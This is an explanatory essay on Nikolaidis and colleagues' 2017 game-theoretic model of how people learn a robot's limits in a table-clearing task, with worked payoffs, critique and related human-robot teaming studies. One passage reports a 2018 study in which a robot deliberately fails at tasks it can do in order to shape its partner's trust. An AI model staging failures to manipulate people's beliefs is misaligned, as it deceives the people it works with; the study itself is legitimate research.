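# Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues' game-theoretic model of how people adapt to robots

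## The problem, the task and the game theory needed

In human-robot collaboration, a robot shares a task with a person, for instance in a factory or at home. People often start with wrong ideas about what the robot can do, partly because few of them have worked with one and partly because of what popular culture has led them to expect, and the team's performance can suffer badly. In 2017 Stefanos Nikolaidis, Swaprava Nath, Ariel Procaccia and Siddhartha Srinivasa, all at Carnegie Mellon University, published a mathematical model of how a person's ideas about a robot change as she works with it, and of how the robot can take that change into account when it plans. Their paper, *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, appeared at that year's ACM/IEEE conference on Human-Robot Interaction (HRI) and uses one example throughout.

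In the example, a person and a robot have to clear a table. The person puts blue cups in a blue bin and the robot puts bottles in a red bin. They repeat the whole job several times, and each repetition is called a round. The person can also move the bins or pour the water out of a bottle, and the robot can stay idle if that is better than picking something up. They try to get as many objects into the bins as possible.

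She is missing two facts. First, the robot has no information about the position of a green bin next to the blue one, so when it reaches for a bottle it may hit the green bin and push the blue one off the table. Second, the robot can't lift the bottle farthest from its base, which is full of water. Lifting a weight at full stretch takes more torque (turning force) at the joints than lifting it close in, and this bottle needs more than the motors can supply. If the robot tries, its control software aborts and it stops moving. She could easily prevent both problems by moving a bin and emptying the bottle, but she has no reason to do either until something goes wrong, and in the model the robot cannot explain its limits in words.

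### The payoff table

The payoff matrix R has a row for each robot action and a column for each human action. Each entry is the team's reward for that pair of actions. Nikolaidis and colleagues print only the part shown below, which leaves out the human actions that don't affect the result.

| Robot action | Clear cups | Clear cups and move bin | Clear cups, move bin and empty bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
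| Stay idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pick up closest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Pick up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

If the robot stays idle, the blue bin is safe and the two cups in it count for 2, whatever she does. If the robot goes for the closest bottle and she hasn't moved a bin out of the way, the blue bin goes over the edge with the cups inside, and only the one bottle counts, for a total of 1. If she has moved a bin, the cups survive and the total is 3. Emptying the far bottle adds nothing in this row, because the robot never touches it. In the bottom row, the robot grasps the far bottle. If that bottle is still full, the robot fails and the round is worth 0. If she has emptied it and moved the bin, two bottles and two cups make 4.

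The 0 in the middle of the bottom row is a little odd. The entries are supposed to be counts of objects in bins, and someone who has cleared the cups and moved the bin should have two cups put away even if the robot then fails. The only reason the authors give is that the robot fails, so this 0 looks more like a score for a failed round than a count. This matters because their whole argument depends on the person who moves the bin and leaves the water in the bottle.

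As the robot attempts more, the payoffs fall from 2 to 1 to 0 in the first column and rise from 2 to 3 to 4 in the last. The robot's most ambitious action is therefore its worst with an uninformed partner and its best with an informed one. With a partner who only knows to move the bin, the closest bottle is the right choice. If the robot assumed that an uninformed partner would never learn, it would do best to stand still, which earns 6 points over three rounds. Two players who both knew the payoff table would earn 12. To get near 12, the robot may have to use a round on an action that goes badly, so that its partner can see why. In *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, a summary of this line of research, Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) describe this as failing on purpose in order to teach.

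In game theory, this is called a repeated game with identical payoffs. "Repeated" means that the same matrix applies in every round, for a known number of rounds T, and the robot tries to maximise the total payoff over all of them. Only what the person has learned carries over from one round to the next. "Identical payoffs" means that both players receive the same number from each cell, so they have nothing to bargain over and no motive to mislead each other. If both knew R, they would play the pair of actions with the highest entry every time.

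The difficulty is that the robot knows R from the start, whereas the person acts on her own believed payoff matrix, R^H, which may be wrong. Nikolaidis and colleagues call R^H the human reward function. This name can mislead, because the person wants full bins throughout the task and only her belief about which actions fill them changes.

Her best response to a robot action is the human action with the highest payoff in that row of the matrix she believes. By the true matrix, the best response to "pick up both" is to clear the cups, move the bin and empty the bottle. The best response to "pick up closest" is to move the bin, and whether she also empties the bottle makes no difference. At the start, though, she has seen no bin fall and no lift fail, so Nikolaidis and colleagues assume that she answers every robot action by just clearing cups. They also assume that she always chooses the best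 response according to her beliefs, so she chooses badly only when her matrix is wrong.

### Leaders and followers

In each round the robot picks a row first, and the person sees which one and picks a column in reply. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich Freiherr von Stackelberg, who published a model of competing firms in 1934. The first player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the second, the follower, observes it and plays a best response. "Leader" implies no authority here. By going first, the leader can work out the reply to each possible move in advance and choose its move accordingly.

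Nikolaidis and his co-authors came to this through Stackelberg security games, in which the leader is a security agency with more sites to protect than patrols to send. *Commitment Without Regrets* (2015), by Balcan, Blum and colleagues, including Procaccia, who also co-wrote the Nikolaidis paper, describes the standard version. The defender commits to a randomised schedule of patrols. The attacker studies the schedule and strikes the target with the highest expected payoff, weighing what he gains if it is unguarded against what he loses if it is guarded. In an example from *Stackelberg Security Games* (2018), by Sinha, Fang and colleagues, one target is worth 4 to the attacker if unguarded and −4 if guarded, so guarding it half the time reduces his expected gain to zero. Sinha and colleagues trace the method's practical use from road checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport in 2007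 to the scheduling of US air marshals and of Coast Guard patrols in Boston, New York and other ports.

The human-robot model keeps the order of play, the repetition and the follower who best-responds. Nikolaidis and colleagues also assume that the robot knows the true payoff matrix before the first round. They base this assumption on early work on security games, which relied on experts to specify both sides' payoffs, with impressive results.

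The precedent is weaker than it sounds. Balcan and colleagues regard the need to know the attacker's payoffs as arguably the most severe limitation of the basic security model, since estimates from risk analysts and historical data are usually very uncertain, and in their own paper they try to manage with less knowledge. Assuming known payoffs does no harm in the table-clearing task, because the researchers laid out the bins themselves and knew the motors' limits. But it does mean, oddly, that the robot has no information about where the green bin is and yet has an exact figure for the penalty for hitting it. Before a robot could use the model in a stranger's kitchen, somebody would have to work out the payoff matrix.

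Other parts of the security model had to change. A defender randomises because a predictable patrol is easy to avoid, but a robot whose partner shares its goal has no reason to be unpredictable, and its plan in the 2017 paper specifies one action for each state of the partner's knowledge. The bigger change is in the follower. In Balcan and colleagues' model, a different type of attacker from a known list can appear in each round, but each type's payoffs stay fixed. Nikolaidis and his co-authors model a single follower throughout, and the payoffs she believes in can change from round to round, with some probability, depending on the robot's last action.

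### The bounded-memory model of 2016

Nikolaidis had already tried a simpler account of how people adapt to robots, a bounded-memory model that he, Anton Kuznetsov, David Hsu and Srinivasa presented at the same conference in 2016, in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*. It is the first of two models in the chapter on human adaptation in his doctoral thesis, also called *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017). The second, under the heading "A Best-Response Model", comes from the table-clearing paper.

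The task is for a person and a robot to carry a table out of a room. The robot can end up facing the door (Goal 1) or facing back into the room (Goal 2). Goal 1 is better because the robot's sensor then has a clear view of the exit, but the person does not know this and may well prefer Goal 2. At each step, both choose a direction to rotate the table. If they choose the same direction, the table turns; otherwise it stays where it is.

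In this model the person has a strategy of her own and attributes one to the robot, judging by the last few steps. That is the bounded memory, and it draws on Herbert Simon's argument that people often lack the time and the mental capacity for perfectly rational decisions. At the next step she switches to the robot's strategy with probability α, or keeps her own with probability 1 − α. This α is her adaptability, and it is a trait of the person, her willingness to go along with the robot. (The 2017 paper uses the same letter for something else, the probability that she learns from what the robot does.)

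The robot cannot observe her adaptability directly, so it has to estimate this from her behaviour. Nikolaidis and colleagues allowed five possible values: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Suppose that all five start out equally likely, that she and the robot have just pulled in different directions, and that she now insists on hers. A person with adaptability α does this with probability 1 − α. Ignoring the model's small allowance for random behaviour, the probabilities of the five values become 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and her expected adaptability drops from 0.5 to 0.25. If she keeps insisting, the robot turns the table as she wants, but if she switches, it continues towards Goal 1.

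The length of the memory mattered. In a pilot study with 30 people, the model looked back only one step, and in 23% of cases person and robot swapped directions back and forth, like two pedestrians trying to get past each other, because the robot mistook a person's return to her own first choice for a concession. The main experiment used a memory of three steps and ran online with 69 participants, who clicked buttons and watched videos of the table turning. All of them initially preferred the worse goal. Among those who worked with the adaptive robot, 57% switched to the better one, compared with 26% of those whose robot had first learned their preference by swapping roles with them. Participants also found the adaptive robot more trustworthy than one that pushed for Goal 1 regardless, though the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048).

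This is a sensible model of people carrying a table. There are two ways to do the job, each sufficient on its own, and a person who feels the robot pulling the other way can join in without understanding why. Some participants who were willing to adapt guessed at the robot's reasons. One guess was that it might not be able to move backwards, which was wrong but made no difference to the result.

Clearing a table requires more of the person. The robot lifts bottles while she moves bins and pours out water, so she cannot simply imitate it and has to work out which of her own actions should go with the robot's. Suppose the robot reaches for the closest bottle and the blue bin falls. In the next round she will probably move one of the bins out of the way. She has then adapted to the robot, but she has not adopted its best plan, which also requires her to empty the far bottle, because she has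 learned nothing about that bottle from what she has seen so far.

The 2016 model cannot represent this person. It allows her either to keep just clearing cups, the first column of the payoff table, or to adopt the whole optimal strategy, the third column. She is in the second column, where the team earns 3 points as long as the robot keeps to the closest bottle. If the robot took the moved bin as a sign that she had adopted the whole strategy, it would reach for both bottles to earn 4 points, and the team would earn 0 for that round.

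## The model of a person who learns one robot action at a time

The person who moves a bin but leaves the water in the bottle has learned one row of the payoff matrix but not another, so Nikolaidis and colleagues describe her knowledge row by row. The true payoff when the robot takes action i and the person takes action j is r(i, j), and r^H(i, j) is what she believes that payoff to be. When the robot plays row i, her best response is the action j with the highest r^H(i, j), but the team receives r(i, j).

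Each time the robot plays row i, the person learns every true payoff in that row with probability α and otherwise learns nothing. Her beliefs about the other rows don't change either way. For the table-clearing task, Nikolaidis and colleagues set α at 0.9 and assumed that she learns nothing when the robot stands idle.

As Nikolaidis notes in his thesis, the person's beliefs determine her action, so future payoffs are uncertain only because the robot can't be sure what she will have learned. A plan picks a row for each round and each state of her knowledge, and the best plan is the one with the highest expected total payoff.

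### When she learns and what the robot can tell

Nikolaidis and colleagues work out three variants of the model. In M1, the person learns before she acts. For example, she might see the arm heading for the green bin and move the bin in time. The robot can then tell from that round's payoff whether she has learned.

In M2 she learns only after she has acted, for example by watching the bin fall. The robot then finds out before the next round whether she has understood, which it could do by asking her or by interpreting her facial expressions and head movements. In M3 she also learns after acting, but the robot can find out whether she has understood only by playing the row again and seeing what she does.

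For M3, the robot keeps one of three values for each row.

| State of the row | What has happened so far | Probability that she knows the row | Next state if the robot plays the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The robot has not played the row | 0 | ψ |
| ψ | The robot has played it, but she has not yet given the best response | α | 1 with probability α, otherwise ψ |
| 1 | She has given the best response | 1 | 1 |

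ψ always stands for the same probability, α, however many rounds have passed. Suppose the robot reaches for both bottles a second time and she again leaves the water in. She evidently learned nothing from the first failure, but the second gives her another chance to learn, so the probability that she now knows the row is α again. With α at 0.9, the robot expects 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.6 points whenever it plays "pick up both" in state ψ.

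Each of the m rows can be in any of three states, so the person has 3^m possible states. The table-clearing task has three rows and therefore 27 states, but only 9 matter because the person learns nothing from the idle row. Ten robot actions would give 59,049 states and twenty about 3.5 billion, and the time to compute the best plan also grows exponentially. In M1 and M2, the robot always knows which rows the person has learned, so ψ is not needed. That still leaves 2^m states, and the fast planning method for these variants depends on a further result about the form of the best plan.

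### Partial adaptation and its alternatives

Nikolaidis and colleagues use the term partial adaptation when the person learns only the row that the robot has just played. They compare it with complete adaptation, in which she learns the whole matrix with probability α after the robot plays any one informative row. Under complete adaptation, a robot that reaches for the closest bottle and knocks the bin off the table has a 90% chance of teaching her to empty the other bottle, which the robot never touched.

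In the conference paper, Nikolaidis and colleagues describe complete adaptation as an assumption of the earlier work on mutual adaptation, which isn't quite right. The person in the 2016 model copies the robot's strategy and need not know why it is better. A person who adapts completely knows every payoff and can work out a reply to anything the robot does. The two assumptions still lead to the same mistake in the table-clearing game, because under both, the person goes straight from clearing only cups to doing everything right. The corresponding passage in the thesis doesn't attribute complete adaptation to the earlier work.

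She also differs from a learner in inverse reinforcement learning, who watches someone act, assumes that the actions make sense and looks for a reward function that would explain them. A person who learned this way might see a robot that knows its own limits reach for the far bottle, and conclude that the robot expected her to empty the bottle. In the 2017 model she draws no such conclusion. Even in M1, where she learns as the robot begins to move, she learns the payoffs in the row but not the robot's reasons for choosing it.

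### Objections to the premises

In this model, the robot's payoffs are correct from the start and never change, so only the person can be wrong. Suppose somebody replaces the full bottle with one that the robot can lift. The robot reaches for both bottles and succeeds, and the person sensibly leaves the new one alone from then on. According to the robot's matrix, she should have emptied it. In M3, the row would stay at ψ however often they played it, and the robot would keep expecting her to learn something false.

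The model assumes that the learning probability, α, is known and is the same for every row. It is hard to believe that α is the same for every row even in the table-clearing task, since the reason for a failure is obvious when a bin falls off a table but not when the robot stops in the middle of a lift. The experimenter helped participants by telling them that the motors had exceeded their torque limits and briefly explaining how torque depends on distance and force. Nikolaidis and colleagues concede that α depends on the task and the population, and that people from outside a university campus might need a different value. They conjecture that their theoretical results also hold with a separate α for each row, but leave this to future work.

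Another problem is that the model uses the same α for every attempt. Someone who has watched the lift fail four times and still leaves the bottle full is unlikely to learn from the fifth failure, yet the robot would still put her chance of learning at 0.9. The 2016 model handles this better because its robot lowers its estimate of a stubborn partner's adaptability. Nikolaidis writes in his thesis that people vary a great deal and treats adaptability as unknown, but he does so for the table-carrying model.

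In the model, a person also cannot forget what she has learned. This does no harm over three rounds in one session, but it could in a home where the robot helps with the dishes once a month. A row in state 1 stays in state 1, so if she forgot about the bottle, the robot would still reach for it with complete confidence, the team would score 0, and the robot would have no reason to change its plan.

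The model's central premise is that a person who learns about one row learns nothing about the other rows, and this is false in the paper's own example. The robot can hit the green bin on its way to both bottles just as it can on its way to the closest one. Anyone who has seen the blue bin fall will want to move a bin in either case. In the model, though, she goes back to just clearing cups as soon as the robot reaches for both bottles. The error doesn't show in the payoff table, because in that row she earns 0 with or without moving a bin as long as the bottle is full.

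Nikolaidis and colleagues cite a 2015 finding by Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa that a robot's conversational speech affects how capable people think it is at physical tasks, so one robot action can change beliefs about other actions. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest handling this with probabilistic graphical models, which represent how one belief depends on another.

People seem more likely to learn about causes than about rows. From one failed lift, she might conclude that the robot can't lift anything heavy at full stretch, and apply that to saucepans and shopping bags too. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) describes a similar method for the reverse case, in which an agent works out what its partner can do. The agent tries different assumptions about the partner's abilities, simulates the joint plan that would follow from each, and compares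 these plans with what it has seen. It then uses its estimate in the next task with the same partner. A person who learned about robots this way would fall somewhere between partial and complete adaptation, depending on how much the rows had in common.

The model also assumes that she never experiments and always does whatever looks best in the current round. But in the payoff table, clearing the cups, moving a bin and emptying the bottle is at least as good as any other response to every robot action. Because precautions don't lower the payoff, a careful person could get the maximum without having learned anything, and some participants did empty the bottle before any failure because there was time. In M3 the robot would treat this as proof that they knew the row. Its plan would still work, but only as long as they kept taking the precaution.

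The person in the model also doesn't plan ahead or consider the robot's intentions. If she suspected that the robot was failing on purpose, she could look for the lesson and might learn more from one failure than the model allows.

### Later models of partners who adapt

*Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming*, a short paper from the multi-agent systems conference AAMAS 2026, studies partners who do reason about the robot. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) use Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game in which two players have to agree on a recipe. They build up the reasoning in levels. Level-0 agents follow fixed strategies. Level-1 partners, who stand in for people, train with a range of these agents and learn to adapt to whichever one they meet. The level-2 agent, in the robot's role, then trains with the level-1 partners.

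The level-1 partners learned to wait until the other player's intention was clear, and the level-2 agent learned to commit first so that they would follow. When paired with eight simulated partners that were not used in its training, the level-2 agent succeeded in 90% of episodes, compared with 57.5% for the next best method.

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026), a longer paper by the same team, added a test with people. The researchers had 25 participants play ten episodes with their new agent and ten with PACE, the strongest of the existing methods they tried. The pairs delivered the dish in 79.6% of episodes with the new agent and 52.0% with PACE. In simulations, existing methods succeeded about 95% of the time with partners who never changed but only 35% to 56% of the time with partners who adapted, which suggests why PACE did worse with people. When the researchers retrained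 the same kinds of agent with adaptive partners, success rates rose to between 68% and 92%.

The 2017 model assumed a known learning rule, but in this work the agent has to find out through practice how its partners respond to it. The work also lets the partner reason about the agent, although Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that real people may adapt in some other way. However, the partners adapt only their choice of recipe, and they have no false beliefs about what the agent can do. In one version, each partner could make only some of the recipes, and the agent learned to hold a single ingredient and watch whether its partner fetched the matching one.

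*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) includes a game much closer in form to the table-clearing one. Two players use the same payoff matrix for twenty rounds and have to choose matching actions, and in some versions certain matches have higher payoffs than others. Some partners stick to a single action, and others can adapt to several actions but not all. In the terms of the 2017 model, the learning probability is zero for some rows, and the agent doesn't know which.

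Sriraman and colleagues' agent learned to hold out for a better match for three to six rounds before giving in to a partner who wouldn't adapt, whereas most of the other methods gave in within three. Across their three tasks, when some solutions had higher rewards than others, holding out lowered the agent's reward by up to 5% with rigid partners and raised it by 10% to 50% with adaptive ones. Like a robot that drops a bin to teach a person, the agent risks a loss now for better rounds later. But it is testing its partner's limits and has none of its own to reveal. It was also tested only with simulated partners.

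Some research still focuses on partners who don't change. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) acknowledges that people adapt to their partners over time, but covers only first encounters, when a player's habits are fairly fixed. Its tests used artificial partners, and a study with people was still unfinished.

Papers from Nikolaidis's own laboratory, ICAROS at the University of Southern California, make different assumptions about people. Several from 2024 and 2025 are about learning a person's preferences. Others are about unfamiliar partners, and in some of these the partner does not change. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, including Nikolaidis, sort simulated Overcooked players into groups by strategy and train a specialist to play with each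 group. The agent then works out which group a new partner belongs to. They tested the agent on simulated players that learned nothing about it.

In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also used Overcooked to study which training partners are most useful. Partners that helped an agent learn to infer what others believe and intend improved its teamwork with strangers more than partners with very varied behaviour did.

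Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), again with Nikolaidis, let the partner change strategy mid-game in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*. Their agent keeps a weight for each known strategy and raises the weights of those that predict the partner's moves. At every step it also spreads a little weight evenly across all of them, so that it can quickly return to a strategy it had ruled out. In an online study with 119 people, teams with this agent scored higher than teams with either of two other agents. Li and colleagues mention that a partner may change because of the agent's influence or because she is still learning the task. Their method, though, treats changes as equally possible at any moment regardless of what the agent does, so the agent adapts to changes but has no reason to cause them.

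*Integrating Field of View in Human-Aware Collaborative Planning* (Hsu, Defranco and colleagues, 2025) is the closest of the laboratory's recent papers to the 2017 idea. Its planner accounts for how little of her surroundings a person sees at once, and lets the robot choose movements that enter her view to influence which subtask she takes on next. In a user study with a cooking task, the planner reduced interruptions and redundant actions by the participants, and the researchers saw similar behaviour in a virtual-reality kitchen. As in the 2017 work, the robot acts partly to change what its partner knows, but here she lacks facts about the kitchen rather than about the robot's limits.

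## How the robot decides when to reveal its limits, and the test with people

If the robot reaches for both bottles in the first round, the team misses out on the 2 points it would have earned had the robot stayed idle. But there is a 90% chance that the person learns the right response, after which the team can earn 4 points in every round. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many rounds are left.

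### Why the costly lesson comes first

The calculation is simplest in M2, the variant in which she learns after acting and the robot then finds out whether she has learned. Let c be what the team earns from a row she doesn't yet know, and b the highest payoff in that row. Suppose that n rounds are left, that she has learned nothing so far, and that V(n) is the most the robot can expect from those rounds. Playing the row is then worth

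c + α(n − 1)b + (1 − α)V(n − 1).

The first term is the payoff of the lesson itself. The second covers the case in which she learns the row and the robot plays it until the end. In the third she has learned nothing, and the robot has to choose again with one round fewer. Applied to the payoff table with α at 0.9, the formula gives the values below. (They are arithmetic from the table, and Nikolaidis and his co-authors don't print them. Idling teaches nothing, so its value is 2 + V(n − 1).)

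| Rounds left | Stay idle | Pick up closest bottle | Pick up both bottles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.8 | 7.6 |

The lesson that sacrifices the most immediate reward is the best choice with three rounds left but narrowly the worst with two. A robot that reaches for both bottles in round 1 and finds that its partner has learned nothing should therefore stand idle for the rest of the game. In M1, the lesson is worthwhile even in the last round because the partner can act on it immediately, and the same three rounds are worth about 11.56.

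The formula assumes that the robot keeps playing a row once she has learned it. Nikolaidis and colleagues prove this in two lemmas, one for M1 and one for M2. Once she has learned at least one row, the robot's best plan is to play the learned row with the highest payoff in every remaining round, without teaching her a better one.

This is surprising at first, since one might expect a robot to start with a cheap lesson and work up to an expensive one. Suppose that she has learned the row for the closest bottle, worth 3 a round, and that the robot considers teaching her the row for both. In M2, with n rounds left, this pays only if

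α(n − 1)(4 − 3) > 3 − 0.

The right-hand side is what the robot gives up in the round of the lesson, which is the same whenever the lesson takes place. The left-hand side is the expected gain afterwards, which grows with the number of rounds left. So if the lesson is worth giving now, it would have been worth more a round earlier. The robot would also have given up less at the start, when she knew neither row and it would have lost only the 1 point from the closest bottle. A plan that first teaches the row that requires the smaller sacrifice, and later the one that requires the larger, can always be improved by starting with the latter. The proof takes the last round in which a supposedly best plan abandons a learned row, and shows that the plan should have made the move sooner.

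The lemmas greatly reduce the computation. Once the person has learned a row, the robot can compute the rest of the game with a single multiplication, so it only has to plan for the case in which she has learned nothing. It compares m actions in each of T rounds, so the running time is O(mT), meaning it grows in proportion to m times T. With twenty robot actions and three rounds, that is 60 comparisons, whereas M3 would have about 3.5 billion states.

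The algorithm printed in the paper and the thesis counts T − t remaining rounds for a learned row, which leaves out round t itself. A robot that followed it exactly would stand idle throughout the table-clearing game, so the program used in the experiment presumably included round t.

A more serious problem for anyone who wants to use the result is that the argument assumes the person starts the game knowing none of the rows. If she remembers from yesterday that she should move a bin, and ten rounds remain, a robot that followed the algorithm would stay with the closest bottle and earn 30 points. Trying once to teach her the other row, and going back to the closest bottle if she doesn't learn, would earn 35.1 points on average.

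### The plan when the robot cannot tell

In M3, the robot has to play the row again to find out whether the person has learned. There is no result as simple as the lemmas for this case, but the table-clearing game is small enough to work through by hand. The figures below are again calculated from the payoff table, with α = 0.9 and three rounds.

| Robot's plan | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
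|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bottles every round | 0 | 3.6 | 3.96 | 7.56 |
| Closest bottle every round | 1 | 2.8 | 2.98 | 6.78 |
| Idle every round | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Closest, then both twice: expected under complete adaptation | 1 | 3.6 | 3.96 | 8.56 |
| Closest, then both twice: result if she learns only the row played | 1 | 0 | 3.6 | 4.6 |

The 3.96 in the first line combines a 90% chance that she has already shown she knows the row, which makes the round worth 4, with a 10% chance that she hasn't, which leaves it worth 3.6 as before. This is the best plan, and it scores less than 0.05 points below the 7.6 of M2, so knowing whether she has learned helps very little here.

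The last two lines describe a robot that assumes complete adaptation, so it picks the lesson that gives up the least reward. It goes for the closest bottle, loses the bin, and then reaches for both bottles with a partner who doesn't know that one of them should be empty. The robot predicts the highest total in the table but gets the lowest, below even that of a robot that does nothing.

By the same arithmetic, the first three plans are all worth 6 when α is about 0.63. Below that, the robot should stand idle, and above it, reaching for both bottles is best. Reaching for both therefore remains the best plan even if the estimate of 0.9 is off by a fair amount, but a robot that overestimated its partner too much would waste rounds trying to teach her things she didn't learn.

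Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) avoid choosing such a number in advance. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, they fit a model of learning to recordings of people getting used to a robot, and the robot plans with the fitted model. In a study, they used this method to teach people to operate a robot arm better by remote control. However, the model applies only to the kind of task it was fitted to, and Tian and colleagues still call influencing human learning an open problem.

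### The experiment

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested their plan on 60 people from a university campus, each of whom cleared the table three times with a real robot. Each person worked with only one version of the robot, which assumed either partial or complete adaptation and either could tell whether the person had learned (M2) or could not (M3). In the M2 setting, the experimenter asked participants after each round what they would do if the robot repeated its action, and typed into the program whether they had learned.

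Teams earned more when the robot assumed partial rather than complete adaptation. Their mean total over three rounds was 42% higher when the robot couldn't observe learning and 52% higher when it could. An analysis of variance, which compares differences between groups with variation within them, found a clear effect of the adaptation model (F(1,56) = 18.58, p < 0.001). Observability had no significant main effect. In the model, observing the person's learning is worth only 0.04 points under the best plan, so three rounds of this game were unlikely to show an effect.

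In the M3 setting, the arithmetic above predicts an advantage of 64%. The 42% is smaller partly because people didn't always wait to be taught. In the complete-adaptation group, six of ten participants left the bottle full in round 2, as the partial model predicts, but the other four emptied it. Two of these four said there had been enough time. In the partial-adaptation group, three of eleven emptied the bottle in round 1, before any failure, and gave the same reason.

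People also learned more slowly than the robot's model predicted. In round 2, 73% of the partial-adaptation group gave the best response, not the predicted 90%. Some of these may have been the people who had emptied the bottle from the start, in which case fewer than 73% learned from the failure. With α at 0.73, reaching for both bottles every round is worth about 6.6 points, only slightly more than the 6 from idling. By round 3 everyone in this group had learned, and the reward closely matched the prediction.

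The experimenter's explanation of the torque limits complicates this, because participants weren't learning from the robot's failure alone. Nikolaidis and colleagues say the error message helped most participants work out that they should empty the bottle. People who had only seen the arm stop would probably have learned less often, and it wouldn't take a very large drop in α to make standing idle the better plan.

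The robot that failed on purpose also faced a fairly easy comparison. Both robots assumed that people learn, and they differed only in how much they expected people to learn from a single failure. No group worked with a robot that treated its partner as unable to learn. Such a robot would have stayed idle and collected 6 points. The experiment is good evidence that people don't learn about the second bottle from watching the blue bin fall, but it is weaker evidence that failing on purpose is worthwhile, because the robot that did so was compared only with a plan that the model ranks below doing nothing.

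To test whether the result depended on this payoff table, the researchers ran simulations with randomly generated payoff matrices and values of α. For each number of rounds, they drew 1,000 matrices and played 100 games on each. With a single round, the two robots did equally well because there was no time to adapt. Over a wide range of longer games, the partial-adaptation robot did better, but its advantage shrank as the games became very long, because the simulated person eventually learned the true payoffs with either robot. The simulations extend the result to other payoffs, but they don't test other ways of learning, because the simulated people all learned one row at a time, as the model assumes.

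### How well failure teaches

In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) point out that when a robot fails at a task, people may not be able to tell what it was trying to do or why it couldn't. They had a simulated robot mime the motion it couldn't complete. If a cup is too heavy to lift, the robot keeps its hand on the cup and raises its elbow to imitate the way the hand would have moved. In an online study with 120 people and five impossible tasks, 95% of those who saw the mime ranked the robot's true goal first, compared with 60% of those who only saw it fail three times. Those who saw the mime were also better at identifying the cause of the failure.

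The gain in recognising the goal was largest for pushing, because it is hard to tell what a robot standing against a shelf is trying to do. The goal of lifting a cup was already fairly clear. The robot's goal is also obvious in the table-clearing task, but the cause of its failure is harder to recognise, so a mime could take over some of the experimenter's work in explaining it.

A robot may be able to reveal its limits without failing. *Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020) included "failure actions" in the robot's planning model, but in practice the robot only hovered over the sweets it was too clumsy to pick up. This gesture uses up a turn but breaks nothing. In a shopping game with 28 participants, teams with this robot earned more in the last three of five rounds than teams whose robot used a standard planner, and participants reported trusting it more. These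 results can't be attributed to the gesture alone, because this robot also learned what its partner was unable to pick up and the standard one did not.

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) extends the idea of deliberate failure. A robot clears a table of plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass, and its partner can take over any object. In one simulation the robot has a 90% chance of breaking the glass, so the partner should step in, but she won't if she trusts the robot too much. The robot begins with the can to see whether she lets it proceed. If she does, it fails with the bottles on purpose so that she will be worried enough to stop it when it reaches for the glass.

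In 10,000 simulated games, this strategy earned an average of −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a robot that tried to keep trust as high as possible. Chen and colleagues did run experiments with people, but the robot always succeeded in those. In the 2017 paper, the robot fails at a lift it really can't do, so its partner learns something true. Chen's robot can lift the bottles but fails on purpose, and its partner reaches a correct belief about the glass from that staged failure.

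The table-clearing model doesn't account for lost trust, so a failure loses only that round's points. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Munjal Desai and others in which early failures lowered trust far more than late ones, and the lemmas would have the robot fail early. But the damage may not last. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed people videos of a robot moving objects and asked them to bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. A success right after a failure had the same effect on their view of the robot's reliability as a success with no failure before it. That is encouraging for a plan in which one bad round usually leads to two good ones, although watching a video is different from seeing a robot knock one's own cups off a table.

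### Telling people instead

The robot could instead say what it needs. Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues tested speech in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), using the table-carrying task from 2016, in which the person tends to prefer the worse of two directions. The study ran online with 151 participants in three groups. In every group, the robot could also push for the better direction by turning the table.

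| What the robot could say | Participants who switched to the better direction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| That it thought it knew the best way of doing the task | 79% |
| A direct command, such as to rotate the table clockwise | 100% |

The command did significantly better than either alternative. The difference between the two alternatives, 79% and 60%, was not statistically significant. In a follow-up with 52 people, the researchers removed the "I think" and the 79% rose to 90%, but this increase wasn't significant either.

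Participants also rated how trustworthy the robot was on a five-point scale. The ratings for the commanding robot and the silent one were equivalent, to within half a point. The test could not establish that the robot that claimed to know best was rated equivalent to the silent one, and Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that it failed to retain people's trust. That goes a little too far, since failing to show that two ratings are equivalent doesn't show that one is lower. The participants' comments do suggest that they trusted it less, though, and one complained that the robot "thinks that he knows better than me".

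The researchers describe this sentence as telling people why the robot acts as it does, but the robot never gave the reason, which was that its sensor needed a clear view of the door. Nikolaidis acknowledges in his thesis that a more informative explanation might have worked better, and adds that participants could not check the claim. A failed lift, by contrast, is evidence they can see.

Even so, the result weakens the case for deliberate failure. If the robot could ask its partner to move a bin and empty the far bottle, and she did so every time, the team would earn 12 points instead of an expected 7.56. She might not understand the request and the robot might have to repeat it, but repeating a sentence is better than playing a round that earns 0 points. People may be less willing to comply when a command means extra work than when it means clicking a different arrow, and neither study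 directly compared speech with deliberate failure.

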